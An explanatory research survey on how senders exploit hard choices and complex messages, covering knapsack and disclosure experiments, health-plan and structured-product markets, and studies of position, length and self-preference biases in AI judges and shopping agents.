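Trying harder may not help either. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants a placebo in one session and a different stimulant in each of three others. On methylphenidate, people spent 29 seconds longer per attempt and made about six more moves than on the placebo. Across the three drugs, they found the best bundle about as often as on the placebo, but the average value of their bundles fell slightly. Their first full bundles also had less in common with the best one. The drugs seem to have made the search more random as well as longer, so the experiment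 doesn't isolate the effect of effort.

### Not knowing that a bundle is the best

Of the participants who found the best bundle on their first attempt at an instance, 31.2% failed to find it on their second. Both attempts paid, so participants had good reason to repeat a bundle they knew was best. Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that participants who found the best bundle mostly didn't know they had.

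The conclusion is plausible, but the data don't fully support it. Nobody asked the participants how sure they were. Some may have recognized the best bundle and then forgotten what was in it, and more than two-thirds did find it again. The long, fruitless searching at the end of most attempts is better evidence of uncertainty, since participants who knew they had the best bundle would have stopped.

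### Room for a sender

No sender took part in these experiments, so any implications for persuasion are inferred. Since 37.4% of attempts found the best bundle and the average across all attempts was 97.4% of the maximum value, the other attempts must have averaged about 96%. Suppose a sender offers a typical unsuccessful participant a different bundle worth 97% of the maximum. If she switches to the more valuable bundle, she gains a little and ends up with the items the sender picked.

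How much choice he has depends on how many bundles reach 97%. If only one in a hundred of the 1,381 full bundles in an average instance did, he would have about 14 to choose from. These need not be similar, since a bundle's value in the experiment was only weakly related to how many items separated it from the best one (the average correlation was −0.22).

Participants also came closest to the maximum value on the instances they solved least often (a correlation of 0.84, though across only eight instances). This probably means hard instances have many bundles of nearly equal value. If so, a sender has the most freedom exactly when the receiver's losses look smallest.

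The sender might gain even more by providing the first bundle. For example, a shop that starts customers with a filled basket could benefit if people are slow to remove early items. But nobody tested this, and people may be more suspicious of items someone else chose than of their own. The sender would have no influence over a receiver who had already found the best bundle, unless another bundle was worth exactly as much.

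### Yes-or-no versions of hard problems

In later experiments, participants answered yes-or-no questions. When Franco and colleagues asked whether any bundle reached a target value, participants answered correctly 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 48% to 95%.

The same pattern appears in problems other than the knapsack. In a travelling salesperson task, people had 40 seconds to say whether a route of a given length could connect 20 cities. In a satisfiability task, they had 110 seconds to say whether some setting of five switches would light every bulb on the screen. They answered correctly about 85% of the time in both tasks. They spent longer on the theoretically hard instances but still got more of them wrong.

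A measure called instance complexity predicts which questions people will miss. For a knapsack, it is the gap between the target and the best achievable value, divided by the total value of all the items. The smaller this ratio, the harder the question. The three items in the 10 kg example are worth 22 in total, and the best bundle is worth 13. A target of 5 gives a ratio of 8/22, or 0.36, and almost anyone can see that the answer is yes. A target of 14 gives a ratio of 1/22, or 0.05, and with more items the answer would be hard to see. The measure accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between route problems and 47% between knapsacks, but only 17% between switch problems.

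A receiver who checks whether any bundle beats the recommended one is asking whether some bundle reaches a target just above its value. This question is easy if the recommended bundle is poor, because the best bundle is then worth much more than the target. If the recommended bundle is the best or nearly so, the target is very close to the best bundle's value, and people most often get such questions wrong. Receivers would therefore probably catch a sender who recommends a bad bundle but miss one who recommends a bundle worth only a few per cent less than the best. This is also an inference, because the researchers, not an interested party, set the targets in these experiments.

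### Truthful reports that are hard to read

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, added a sender with his own interests, but they made the message hard rather than the choice. In their main experiment, 294 people each played 30 rounds, switching at random between sender and receiver. In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10, with every number equally likely. He had to report it truthfully, but he could have the computer split it into as many as 20 random numbers between −10 and 10. A 3, for example, might reach the receiver as 7, −4, 9 and −9.

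The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. She earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one.

In theory, senders should gain nothing by hiding their number. A sender with a 10 should show it plainly. Once all the 10s have done so, a long report can hide at most a 9, so senders with a 9 should show theirs plainly too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number. Receivers should therefore guess 1 when they see a long report.

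In the experiment, many senders hid their numbers:

| Secret number | Reports of 15–20 numbers | Reports of 1–5 numbers | Average guess minus secret number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15% | +1.18 |
| 2 | 72% | 12% | +0.94 |
| 3 | 62% | 19% | +0.40 |
| 4 | 49% | 28% | +0.23 |
| 5 | 39% | 34% | +0.17 |
| 6 | 25% | 46% | +0.03 |
| 7 | 20% | 58% | −0.11 |
| 8 | 14% | 71% | −0.28 |
| 9 | 13% | 73% | −0.37 |
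| 10 | 9% | 80% | −0.40 |

The last column covers reports of every length. Some of the bias in it is mechanical. Guesses had to be between 1 and 10, so mistakes push the average up at the bottom of the range and down at the top. Pooling all the 20-number reports gives a fairer test. A receiver who understood how senders behaved, and how reliable her own adding was, should be about right on average. The secret numbers behind these reports averaged 3.46, but the guesses averaged 4.11. Part of the difference arose because the computer guessed at random for people who ran out of time. Excluding those random guesses, receivers still guessed 0.48 too high on average.

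Senders with low numbers therefore gained by hiding them. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, those with a 2 earned 71% more than they would have if receivers had always known the number. But senders didn't fully exploit the mistake, since about one in seven of those with a 1 sent a short report.

### Suspicion that people don't act on

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants to estimate the average secret number behind the longest reports. They classed the 12.6% whose estimates were too high as naive. In some sessions, 160 participants also took a test with four sums of 20 numbers each. Of these, 33.8% were overconfident, meaning they overestimated how many sums they had got right.

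As a group, participants were too suspicious. They believed that reports of 16 to 20 numbers hid an average of 2.5, when the true average was 3.6. But when they had such a report in front of them, they guessed 4.2. (They gave their beliefs at the end of the session and earned nothing for accuracy, so the comparison is a rough one.)

Overconfidence would explain this gap. Jin and colleagues estimate that people who answered the adding test in time got the sum right about 72.5% of the time. If a wrong sum is equally likely to be any other number from 1 to 10, a receiver who adds up a long report is right about 85% of the time when she gets 1, but only about 48% of the time when she gets 8, because senders with an 8 rarely send long reports. She should therefore distrust a high sum much more than a low one, but she won't if she thinks she hardly ever makes mistakes.

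To test the explanation, Jin and colleagues simulated receivers who added as badly as the real ones but had correct beliefs about senders and about their own ability. On long reports of numbers from 4 to 7, these receivers guessed 0.18 too low, while real people guessed 0.10 too high. Making 12.6% of the simulated receivers naive still left their guesses 0.15 too low, but making them all overconfident left their guesses 0.02 too high. Overconfidence therefore fits better than naivety, although a simulation can't rule out every other reason people might trust their sums too much.

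People can overrate their advisers as well. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that participants put their own accuracy at 55% when it was 46%, and their advisers' at 56% when it was 45%. They could still tell that one adviser was more accurate than they were and another less accurate. The experiment studied how people combine advice with their own judgement, so its result may not carry over to bundles.

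Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment improved only a little with experience. After every round they learned the secret number, the length the sender had chosen and their own payoff. Their average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Meanwhile, senders whose secret number was 1 made their reports longer, and those whose number was 10 made theirs shorter. Receivers made errors of about the same size on long reports in separate sessions without feedback.

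The receiver's difficulty in this experiment is in reading the message, not in choosing an action, because the best guess is obvious once the receiver knows the sum. The adding is tedious but, like searching a long flat list, not hard in the technical sense. The results therefore concern the receiver's beliefs. They still raise the worry that, with bundles, people may know in general that an interested party's recommendation deserves suspicion and yet trust their own check of it too much.

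### Disclosure tuned to human receivers

A sender who doesn't know which shortcut people take can collect data on their choices and fit a model. Sarit Kraus and co-authors tested this approach in Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues (2013), *Strategic Information Disclosure to People with Multiple Alternatives*. In their main game, a traffic center with partial knowledge of road conditions sends a message to a driver, who picks one of three roads. One road is free and the others have tolls of $4 and $8. The trip takes 3 minutes if traffic is flowing, 9 if it is heavy and 18 if there is a jam. A driver gets $23 for arriving on time, less $1 for each minute late and, apparently, less the toll. (The printed formula omits the toll, but average earnings were too low to result from lateness alone.)

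The center announced its signalling scheme in advance, as in the standard persuasion game. After each message, the software showed participants the correct posterior probabilities, so they didn't have to apply Bayes' rule. The experiment therefore tests how people choose once they have those probabilities.

When the center used a scheme designed for perfectly rational drivers, it earned more than twice what it would have earned from such drivers. People chose roads based on traffic and tolls, and almost ignored how much time they had. For example, a driver whose meeting is in 15 minutes loses nothing by taking a free road with heavy traffic, but in an earlier version of the game people avoided busy roads even when they would have arrived on time.

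Azaria and colleagues used these choices to fit a model in which a road's appeal is a weighted sum of its travel time, toll and traffic level. In the model, drivers choose more appealing roads more often but not always, as in quantal response. Its squared prediction error was 0.065, compared with 0.89 for a model of perfectly rational drivers. Adding random mistakes to the rational model reduced its prediction error only to 0.295, so most of the remaining improvement came from learning what people focused on.

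They then changed the center's goal. It now earned a point if the driver took the most expensive of the roads with the least traffic. New participants faced either a scheme tuned to the fitted model or one designed for rational drivers:

| Scheme | Drivers | Center's average points | Driver's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for rational drivers | 102 | 0.319 | $21.20 |
| Tuned to the fitted model | 119 | 0.431 | $19.00 |

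Tuning raised the center's payoff by about a third and lowered drivers' payoff by about a tenth. The paper reports both differences as statistically significant, but the evidence for the center's gain is modest, since a two-sided test that counts each driver as a success or failure gives a p-value of about 0.08. The tuned scheme may also not have been the best available. The shape of its objective made it hard to optimize, so Azaria and colleagues used trial-and-error search, which does not guarantee finding the optimum.

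The drivers' loss fits the earlier theory about predictable errors. People's steady dislike of traffic and tolls didn't match their payoffs, and the center could take it into account.

Tuning made no clear difference in a second game, in which a seller decided how many sandwiches to make for a conference and an organizer with information about attendance wanted to influence the number. The organizer averaged 0.728 with a tuned scheme and 0.715 with one designed for a rational seller. People chose well in this game because they wanted to sell many sandwiches and waste few, which is close to maximizing profit.

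A sender needs only a few observations to find out which situation he is in. In the road game, ten participants were enough to show that people were not behaving rationally, and Azaria and colleagues suggest collecting 20 to 25 choices before deciding whether to build a model. A company that sees thousands of choices a day would have far more data than that.

### Putting a sender and a hard choice together

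None of these experiments combines a self-interested sender with a combinatorial action. The knapsack participants faced a hard choice, but nobody tried to persuade them. Jin and colleagues' receivers faced a self-interested sender but only had to name a number. The drivers had three roads to choose from, and their errors came from what they cared about or noticed, not from the number of options. People also make such errors outside the laboratory, such as when employees pick health plans that cost more than another available plan whatever happens.

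The results can't simply be added together, because a sender might change how people search. Someone who receives a recommended bundle may start from it and keep most of it, or she may search harder than she would alone because she knows the sender has his own interests. Participants' tendency to start with greedy choices and keep the items they picked early suggests the first possibility. Their suspicion of long reports suggests the second, though it had little effect on their guesses.

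The stakes were also low. A knapsack attempt paid at most $4, and a round of *Complex Disclosure* paid about 73 cents. A person choosing a pension or a supplier might take days, use a spreadsheet or ask a friend. A ten-item knapsack problem is easy with a spreadsheet, so the laboratory results apply best to quick decisions made without tools.

A direct test could simply reuse the eight knapsack instances and add a sender who earns money whenever certain items end up in the bundle. Some participants would see the sender's recommendation before they started, some after they had found a bundle of their own, and some not at all. Researchers would have to record which items people chose as well as what the bundles were worth, because a sender can gain a lot while the receiver's payoff hardly changes.

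## Market evidence on complicated products and large menus

The stakes are higher in real markets than in the laboratory puzzles, but economists can rarely see what buyers understood or what sellers intended. Health insurance is a useful place to start because some plans are worse than others for every possible buyer.

### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

An employee with health insurance usually pays a fixed premium and also the first part of her medical bills, up to a limit called the deductible. A lower deductible normally comes with a higher premium. Suppose two plans pay all bills above the deductible and differ only in price. These figures are invented:

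| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with a $1,000 deductible and a $1,000 premium | Total cost with a $500 deductible and a $1,600 premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,000 | $2,100 |

The low-deductible plan costs $600 more and can save the employee at most $500. It is financially dominated, meaning that she ends up poorer with it whatever her health. Neither pessimism about her health nor a dislike of risk can justify choosing it.

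*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied 23,894 employees of a US firm whose large menu included many dominated health plans. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they shared medical costs, so a higher premium did not buy access to better doctors. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and their excess cost equaled 24% of the premiums they paid. Low earners chose dominated plans more often, and most employees didn't switch to a better plan the following year.

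Bhargava and colleagues asked people to make hypothetical choices and found that dominated plans remained popular even when the menu was much simpler. The experiments also gave little evidence that people understood the cost and were willing to pay it to avoid a high deductible. The main problem was poor understanding of insurance. Comparing two health plans takes a few subtractions, but a buyer has to know which numbers to subtract. These employees therefore differ from the knapsack participants, who understood every item and had trouble only with finding the best combination.

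Employers may offer dominated health plans without intending to exploit anyone. *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor, 2022) compares high- and low-deductible plans across many employers and estimates that the high-deductible plan dominates at roughly half of them, with expected savings typically above $500 a year. Liu and Sydnor suggest that employers may simply be passing on differences in what the plans cost on average. For example, if people who expect large bills prefer the low-deductible plan, its members might cost the employer $2,000 more each, even though the lower deductible is worth at most $500 to any of them. An employer who passed on just a third of that difference would charge about $667 more for the low-deductible plan, so that plan would be dominated.

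### Investment products with complicated formulas

Banks can more clearly benefit from what their customers fail to work out. In *Catering to investors through product complexity*, Célérier and Vallée (2016) examined 53,541 retail structured products that European banks and other distributors sold to households between 2002 and 2010. A structured product pays out according to a formula fixed in advance, usually based on stock prices.

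Fixeo, which the French bank Crédit Agricole sold in 2010, is a fairly typical example. If a European stock index was at or above its starting level after 18 months, the product ended and paid back 112% of the investment. Otherwise it ran for three years and paid 124% if the index had recovered to its starting level by then. If the index had fallen by no more than 40%, buyers got their money back. If it had fallen further, they bore the whole fall, so a buyer would lose 41% of her money if the index ended 41% down.

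Célérier and Vallée measured complexity in three ways, using descriptions that a data company had written in a standard format:

- the number of features in the formula, such as early repayment or a loss below a threshold;
- the number of scenarios, which a program counted by looking for words like "if" and "otherwise";
- the length of the description.

Fixeo had three features, four scenarios and a description of 636 characters. A simple product from 2002, which returned the buyer's money plus half of any rise in the index, had one feature, one scenario and a description of 226 characters.

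They also recorded the headline rate, which is the yearly return in the best case. Fixeo's was 8%, and the average was 8.2%, while the benchmark interest rate averaged 3.7%. Among otherwise similar products, each extra feature was associated with a headline rate 0.29 percentage points higher.

Buyers could find the headline rate in the marketing material, and sometimes in the product's name, but the bank's markup wasn't shown. Célérier and Vallée estimated the markup on 141 products tied to the same index by comparing each product's price with what the bank would have to pay to reproduce its payouts. The markup averaged 0.76% of the investment a year, excluding disclosed fees, and each extra feature added about 0.34 percentage points. Disclosed fees showed no clear relationship with complexity, so a buyer who compared only fees would have missed the higher markups on more complex products.

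More complex products also performed worse. Among products with a known final payout, the average return was 2% a year, 1.7 percentage points less than a safe investment of the same length. Each extra feature was associated with a return 0.40 points lower in the paper's regression table, although the text gives 0.58. These returns come from a period that included the financial crisis, and Célérier and Vallée adjust for risk only by noting which products could lose everything. The markups are better evidence that buyers overpaid, since they don't depend on how the market later moved.

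The buyer here struggled to value each product, and so to form correct beliefs about what it would pay. She had the formula, but the researchers needed specialized software to work out its value. This calculation isn't known to be intractable, unlike the search for bad assets hidden in CDOs, and banks do it routinely, but households can't. A buyer who gives up on it and ranks products by headline rate is using a greedy rule, and a bank can raise that rate by adding conditions that make the best case less likely or the worst case worse.

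### Did the banks intend it?

Célérier and Vallée infer banks' intent from the pattern of sales. When interest rates fell by one point, the gap between headline rates and interest rates widened by 0.64 points, and products became more complex. One would expect this if banks were appealing to customers who missed the higher returns they were used to. Savings banks, which mainly serve low- and middle-income households, sold products with 0.24 more features than commercial banks, after adjusting for other differences.

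That last comparison is weaker than it looks because private banks, whose wealthy customers are among the most sophisticated, also sold products with 0.20 more features than commercial banks did. Only savings banks, whose customers are the least sophisticated, clearly stood out on the number of scenarios.

The claim about banks' motive also softened between versions. The 2016 version describes its results as consistent with banks "strategically using product complexity" to attract buyers who want high returns. The journal version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), calls complexity "a by-product" of the effort to attract them. The second reading fits the evidence better. A bank that wants to advertise 8% when safe investments pay 3% has to add conditions, and these make the product hard to value whether or not the bank intended that.

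Another possibility is that complicated products give some buyers what they want. A cautious investor may value a guarantee she can't easily arrange herself. As Vokata (2022) points out, investors differ in ways researchers can't observe, so high costs and complexity alone don't prove that a product exploits its buyers.

There is also evidence that such products can help. In *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk‐Taking?*, Célérier, Sodini and Vallée (2023) studied products with capital guarantees that arrived in Sweden between 2002 and 2007. Households' expected returns rose as the products spread, most of all for households that had previously avoided risk. The result fits a model in which people dislike losses and judge each investment separately from the rest of their wealth (a form of choice bracketing). A guarantee removes the loss that would have put them off. The seller still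 designs the product around a shortcut, but the buyer may be better off than if she had been offered a plain stock fund and refused it.

### Online shops that frustrate comparison

*Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) gives more direct evidence about sellers' motives. It studies small retailers that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a website that listed offers from cheapest to most expensive. At first Pricewatch ignored shipping charges, and some retailers listed memory modules at $1 and then charged $40 for shipping, which is hard to explain except as an attempt to make their offers look cheaper than they were. Pricewatch then capped the fee at $11. Many retailers charged exactly $11, and one warned that orders with standard shipping might take two weeks to arrive.

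Other retailers exploited the price-comparison software. On Yahoo's shopping search, the five cheapest results for one kind of memory came from merchants who had made the search engine read their price as zero. Their actual prices, which any visitor could see, were 50–100% above Pricewatch's. Sellers can mislead a buyer who compares prices with a program by exploiting the program's shortcuts as well as her own.

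The most widespread tactic was to advertise a low-quality module at a low price and then persuade visitors to buy a better one. Ellison and Ellison had a year of sales data from a firm with two websites, each selling low-, medium- and high-quality modules. Pricewatch ranked sites by the price of their low-quality module. Falling from first to seventh place reduced a site's sales of that module by 83%. It also reduced sales of the medium-quality module by 66% and of the high-quality module by 51%.

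Buyers of medium-quality modules were more likely to choose the website that ranked higher for the cheap module, even though the two websites sold identical products and a fully informed buyer would have had no reason to care about that ranking. The ranking influenced them about as much as the price of the module they bought. They had evidently stopped looking after visiting a few sites near the top of the list. The choice would have been easy with the offers side by side, but buyers had trouble finding and comparing them on a long flat list, so they acted on incomplete beliefs about prices.

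The firm's average markup on memory was about 12%, compared with the 3–6% expected from the fierce price competition for cheap modules. Part of the difference may arise even if nobody makes a mistake. When one of the sites was first on a list for larger modules, 63% of the units it sold were low-quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth. A price cut therefore attracts mostly bargain hunters who don't upgrade. This makes retailers reluctant to cut prices, and in theory can keep markups high even if every buyer correctly guesses the price of the upgrades.

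Nobody has run a laboratory experiment with a pre-filled basket, but one retailer, Tufshop, did something similar. Customers who ordered its basic module reached a page with several upgrades already selected and had to untick each one to decline it. Ellison and Ellison describe the page but had no data on how many customers left the boxes ticked.

### Complexity that informs

Long or technical messages can also contain more information. A company explaining a new technology may need technical language to be precise, whereas splitting a number into 20 parts, as in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, gave the receiver no extra information.

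Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, model a manager who must report news to sophisticated and unsophisticated investors. All investors understand a simple report and can recognize a complex one, but only sophisticated investors can understand a complex one. The manager can issue a simple report, a complex report with more information, or a complex report padded with irrelevant detail. If enough investors are sophisticated, a manager with very good news chooses the informative complex report because she wants the market to react strongly. With very bad news, she pads the report to dampen the reaction. With news in between, she issues a simple report, partly so that investors don't suspect her of padding.

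Complexity should then be highest when the news is very good or very bad. Aghamolla and Smith tested this on about 204,000 quarterly reports by US companies from 1994 to 2019. They measured complexity by features such as word and sentence length, and judged the news by how the share price moved around the earnings announcement. Reports were more complex after large moves in either direction than after small ones. The pattern was stronger in companies with more institutional owners, such as funds, which are presumably more sophisticated.

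The differences are small, however. The Fog index, a common measure of how hard a text is to read, averaged close to 19.6 in every group of companies, from those with the worst news to those with the best. Extreme results might also come from unusual transactions that are hard to describe simply. Aghamolla and Smith adjust for this using the complexity of analysts' questions, and the pattern remains. But they can't tell from their data which complex reports were informative and which were padded, so they infer the manager's motive from the model. For the investor, forming beliefs from the report is harder than deciding whether to buy the shares.

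If Aghamolla and Smith are right, a receiver shouldn't treat complexity alone as a sign of bad news. But their model suggests that managers' freedom to pad reports also harms honest managers. When they remove the option to pad, managers with good news use informative complex reports more often because investors no longer mistake those reports for padding.

### Trials of simpler menus and decision aids

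Giving people the relevant comparison can help them choose. In *Comparison Friction*, Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2012) ran a randomized trial with people who had US Medicare drug plans. Some received a letter showing what each plan would cost them personally. This information was already free to anyone who looked it up, but many buyers skip the arithmetic or don't know how to do it. Among those who got the letter, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the others, and the recipients' predicted costs fell by about $100 a year on average.

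Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in *Improving the Quality of Choices in Health Insurance Markets*, found that the typical school employee in their Oregon data could have saved more than $600 by choosing a better plan. In a randomized trial, decision-support software made little difference, largely because people avoided its recommendations. Employees with fewer plans to choose from did better, although this finding didn't come from the trial.

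A shorter menu can help people who choose no better than before, as long as whoever shortens it removes the bad plans. The benefit of smaller menus can therefore be consistent with *Choose to Lose*, where dominated plans stayed popular in hypothetical choices from simpler menus. However, a seller with his own interests might remove the good plans instead.

Regulators can also simplify the products instead of the menu. In 2010, France set a limit of three features on structured products that put the buyer's capital at risk. Célérier and Vallée's data end that year, so they can't be used to measure the limit's effect. But Fixeo had three features by their count, which is within the limit, and its buyers could still lose everything they invested.

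## Experiments with judges of AI outputs and AI agents that choose

Receivers include a person who asks an AI system for ten drafts and keeps one, a program that ranks chatbot answers, and an AI agent that shops for a customer. The persuasion game maps onto judging as follows.

| Persuasion game | Judging AI outputs |
|---|---|
| State | Whatever makes an output good or bad, such as a bug in a program |
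| Sender | The system that produced the outputs |
| Signalling scheme | The system's trained behavior, which fixes how likely it is to give each output to each request |
| Message | The outputs and any explanations that come with them |
| Action | Accepting, ranking or selecting |

Once training ends, a model is bound to its scheme more firmly than most human senders are. In the standard theory, the receiver knows the scheme, but few judges know how often a given system's confident answers are right. The output is also usually both what the judge acquires and her evidence about it, whereas an apple seller's message is separate from the apple.

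A judge can have a huge number of options. A reviewer of a code change with 30 separate edits could accept any of about a billion subsets. If some pairs of edits conflict, finding the largest subset without a conflict is NP-hard. Most reviewers accept or reject the whole change, which leaves them only two options, but they may then accept a change that would have been better without a few of its edits.

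### Belief or choice?

One might object that a judge who checks a proof or a program is finding out whether a claim is true, not making a choice. Once she knows, accepting or rejecting it is trivial. On this view, her difficulty is like that of Liu's investor, who can't work out what to believe from a disclosure, and has little in common with solving a knapsack problem.

But belief and choice are this separate only for an ideal reasoner. Probability theory gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, so an ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of what she knows. If she has read a program's code, she is certain whether it sorts every list correctly, because the code determines the answer. A real reviewer who is still unsure after reading the same code has the information she needs but hasn't done the computation. We can say that her belief is uncertain and her choice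 is easy, or that she knows the code but can't work out what accepting it is worth. Either way, machine-checked proofs and debates between models are meant to supply the missing computation. The objection would also turn every hard choice into a hard belief, because "B and C make the best bundle" likewise follows from the weights and values.

The distinction still helps us decide what would help the judge. Suppose somebody gave her the correct value of each option or part. If she could then finish quickly, her difficulty was in working out those values, which counts here as a problem of belief. Otherwise, her difficulty was in choosing.

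| Judging task | What remains once she knows those values | Hard step |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an answer is true | Nothing | Belief |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | One pass through the list | Belief |
| Ranking eight answers | Sorting eight numbers | Belief |
| Approving a plan when the alternative is to do nothing | Adding up the parts, if they don't interact | Belief |
| Approving a plan only if no other plan would be better | Ruling out the other combinations | Choice |
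| Deciding which of 30 conflicting edits to accept | Searching up to a billion subsets | Choice |

Having many possible actions isn't enough to put a task in the last two rows. Eight answers can be ranked in 40,320 ways, but sorting them is easy. The last two rows clearly fit the problem of hard choices. Almost all the experiments below belong to the first three rows, so they show which shortcuts judges and agents use on flat lists but don't test combinations.

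### AI agents with many offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. A customer's agent receives a request for one to three items and one or two amenities, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. It searches a directory, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The businesses are fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger of the two markets has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

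An order is worth twice the average price of the items the customer wanted if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. At average prices, she therefore gains as much from a suitable order as she loses from an unsuitable one.

When a perfect search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total payoff. Bansal and colleagues then used an ordinary text search and varied how many results it returned. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market lowered customers' total payoff by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

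A receiver who always finds her best response can't lose from a longer list, because she can ignore the additions. These agents did lose, but the percentages may overstate how often they made mistakes. If all orders cost the average price and were suitable at first, a 44% fall would require only 22% of them to become unsuitable. The same fall would result if 44% of customers ended up buying nothing.

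Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't get better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect the cause is that agents accept offers too early. In a test of timing, agents took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate. When hiring contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

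This looks like satisficing. With a long list, an agent is more likely to contact businesses that don't suit the customer, and one of them may answer first. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis. In a related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in the timing test were also identical, taking the first one left the customer no worse off, so the test shows that agents tend to take the first offer but doesn't measure how much this hurts customers when offers differ.

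The ranking test also showed that a shortcut can be absent in one part of a task and strong in another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position in the search results about equally often, although the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third restaurant 57.1% of the time and the third contractor 66.7%. A business selling to the larger models would gain little from a better position in the search results but a great deal from answering quickly.

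### A page with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) removed the need to search. Their agents had to buy one of eight products, shown on a single page in two rows of four with all the relevant details visible. For each of eight product types, from staplers to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 pages. They shuffled the products' positions at random and varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags, so they could separate the effect of each.

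They summarized the choices with a logit model, whose coefficients imply the following chances of selection if all eight products were identical and each position should get 12.5%:

| Model | Best position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

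With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move allowed a price rise of only 17%. An "Overall Pick" tag from the platform raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6% for the three models in the order of the table. The researchers had assigned the tag at random, so it carried no information about quality. But the agents had no way to detect this, and outside the experiment such a tag might indicate quality. Relying on position is harder to justify, although a shopper could reasonably expect a shop to list better products first.

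Some tests had a correct answer because the eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one about 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated one 28.7% of the time, GPT-4o 71.7%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash never. Mistakes became rarer as the gaps grew. An agent can find the best listing by going through the eight items once, so intractability can't explain these errors, just as it didn't explain why employees chose dominated health plans.

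Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change the effect, and it persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. But a model update can change which position an agent prefers. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview version to the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

The menu always had eight products, so the study can't confirm that longer menus make agents choose worse. Both experiments also used models from 2025, now several versions old, and newer agents may make such errors less often.

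### Position and length in model judges

Developers use AI models as judges of other models' outputs because human grading is slow and expensive. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews earlier findings that an answer's place in the list, its length and its tone affect these judges' decisions, and that the judges favor their own outputs.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, measures position effects by showing each pair of answers in both orders. When asked about overall quality, judges picked the first answer in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons, and the second answer in both orders in 5.4%. They favored the first position on every criterion. The effect was stronger in English than in Urdu, so weak language skills alone don't explain it.

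A bias toward length is harder to test, because a longer answer may really be better. *PRIMEAPE* looks at pairs of answers that human annotators called equally good. When the model judge still picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time (53.6% in Yoruba and 79.4% in Spanish). GPT-4o-mini favored long answers more than people did, by 11.3 points, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favored them slightly less than people did.

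### Do models prefer their own answers?

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separate the two by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions that US physicians had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers calculated

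bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it),

where rank 1 is best. The two middle columns below follow from the reported rates at which each judge placed its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
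| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The average was 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of competitors, but this doesn't by itself show bias, because the other judges also rated its answers the best. The Qwen models were biased even though they rarely ranked themselves near the top.

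Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding names does not prevent it. The judges must be responding to something in the text, such as style or the kind of evidence an answer cites. Removing the scoring criteria left the bias almost unchanged (+1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions). In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places, although in medicine this may partly be because longer answers are more complete.

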